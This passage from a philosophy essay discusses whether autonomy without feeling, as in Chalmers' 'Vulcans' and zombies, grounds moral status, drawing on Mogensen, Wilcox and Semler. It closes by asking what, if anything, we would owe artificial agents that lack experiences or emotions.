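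On this view, some beings could matter morally even though nothing could benefit or harm them. Mogensen argues that welfare requires *affective states*, such as emotions, moods and pains, but that autonomy doesn't. David Chalmers has imagined "Vulcans", who are conscious and have intellectual and moral goals but never feel joy, sorrow, pleasure or pain. Mogensen asks whether it would be permissible to kill any number of them to give a hamster a huckleberry. He thinks it would be wrong, and that their autonomy best explains why. Their consciousness doesn't seem to explain it, since a simple animal that experienced nothing but a low, muffled tone would matter very little, if at all.

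If Mogensen is right, how we read the knowledge condition matters less for moral status. A baby and a cat have feelings, so we can wrong them even if they never act intentionally. Meeting the condition on any of the three readings also doesn't guarantee that an agent is autonomous. Mogensen says an agent is autonomous if it can reflect on what to do, make fairly accurate judgments about it and act on those judgments. He doesn't claim that all these abilities are necessary, but they go well beyond what a dog needs to dig for a bone.

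Wilcox doubts that reflection makes this much difference. Some philosophers say that an animal acts on its strongest desire, whereas we can step back and choose which desires to act on. Following Mark Rowlands, Wilcox replies that we may endorse whichever desire we have the strongest motive to endorse, in which case we have no more control than the animal does. This seems a good reply to the claim that only reflection gives us control over what we do. But we might respect a person's choices because they express her judgment about how to live, which a cat's choices don't do, however much control it has.

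Mogensen is less certain about zombies. If autonomy requires justified beliefs, and these require experience, Vashti's twin isn't autonomous. If she is autonomous, one could still say that autonomy matters only in conscious beings. Mogensen worries that this would be a kind of prejudice, because we would be ignoring something done to the twin that we would object to if it were done to Vashti. But he also reports that Chalmers seems to find it at least reasonable to think that we may kill any number of zombies for a small benefit to someone conscious. Those who share this intuition will doubt that autonomy alone is enough for moral status.

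### Artificial agents

We may build machines that, like zombies, have access to information without experience. Hurley allowed that a sophisticated robot could be an intentional agent without having any experiences, and Semler argues that such a robot could in principle be a moral agent too. She doesn't think simple chatbots qualify, and she expects it will be difficult to give AI systems the necessary abilities. On the access reading, a robot would have to use information flexibly in pursuing its aims, not merely produce the right output when prompted.

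Writers on the welfare of AI systems sometimes distinguish three levels of agency. An *intentional* agent pursues goals using states that work like beliefs, desires and intentions. A *reflective* agent can also think about these states and endorse or reject them, and a *rational* agent can assess whether it has good reasons for them. Wilcox's account requires only the first level, though he would add that any agent that reaches it is sentient. The agents Mogensen calls autonomous are at the third. So if agency is sufficient for moral status, a robot that acted for reasons without feeling anything or assessing its reasons might have that status, but neither of Mogensen's two grounds would apply.

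Mogensen thinks we might soon build AI systems that are conscious and rational but have no emotions, partly because many theories connect emotions with the state of the body. If these systems were autonomous, we would have a duty not to interfere with them, but perhaps little duty to help them. He points out that someone who needs money for food or medicine has a claim on us that she wouldn't have if she wanted it for her church, even if the church mattered more to her. Anything a robot without feelings asked for would be like the money for the church. Semler raises the possibility that, if only conscious beings can be wronged, a robot without experiences could have moral duties to us while we had none to it.
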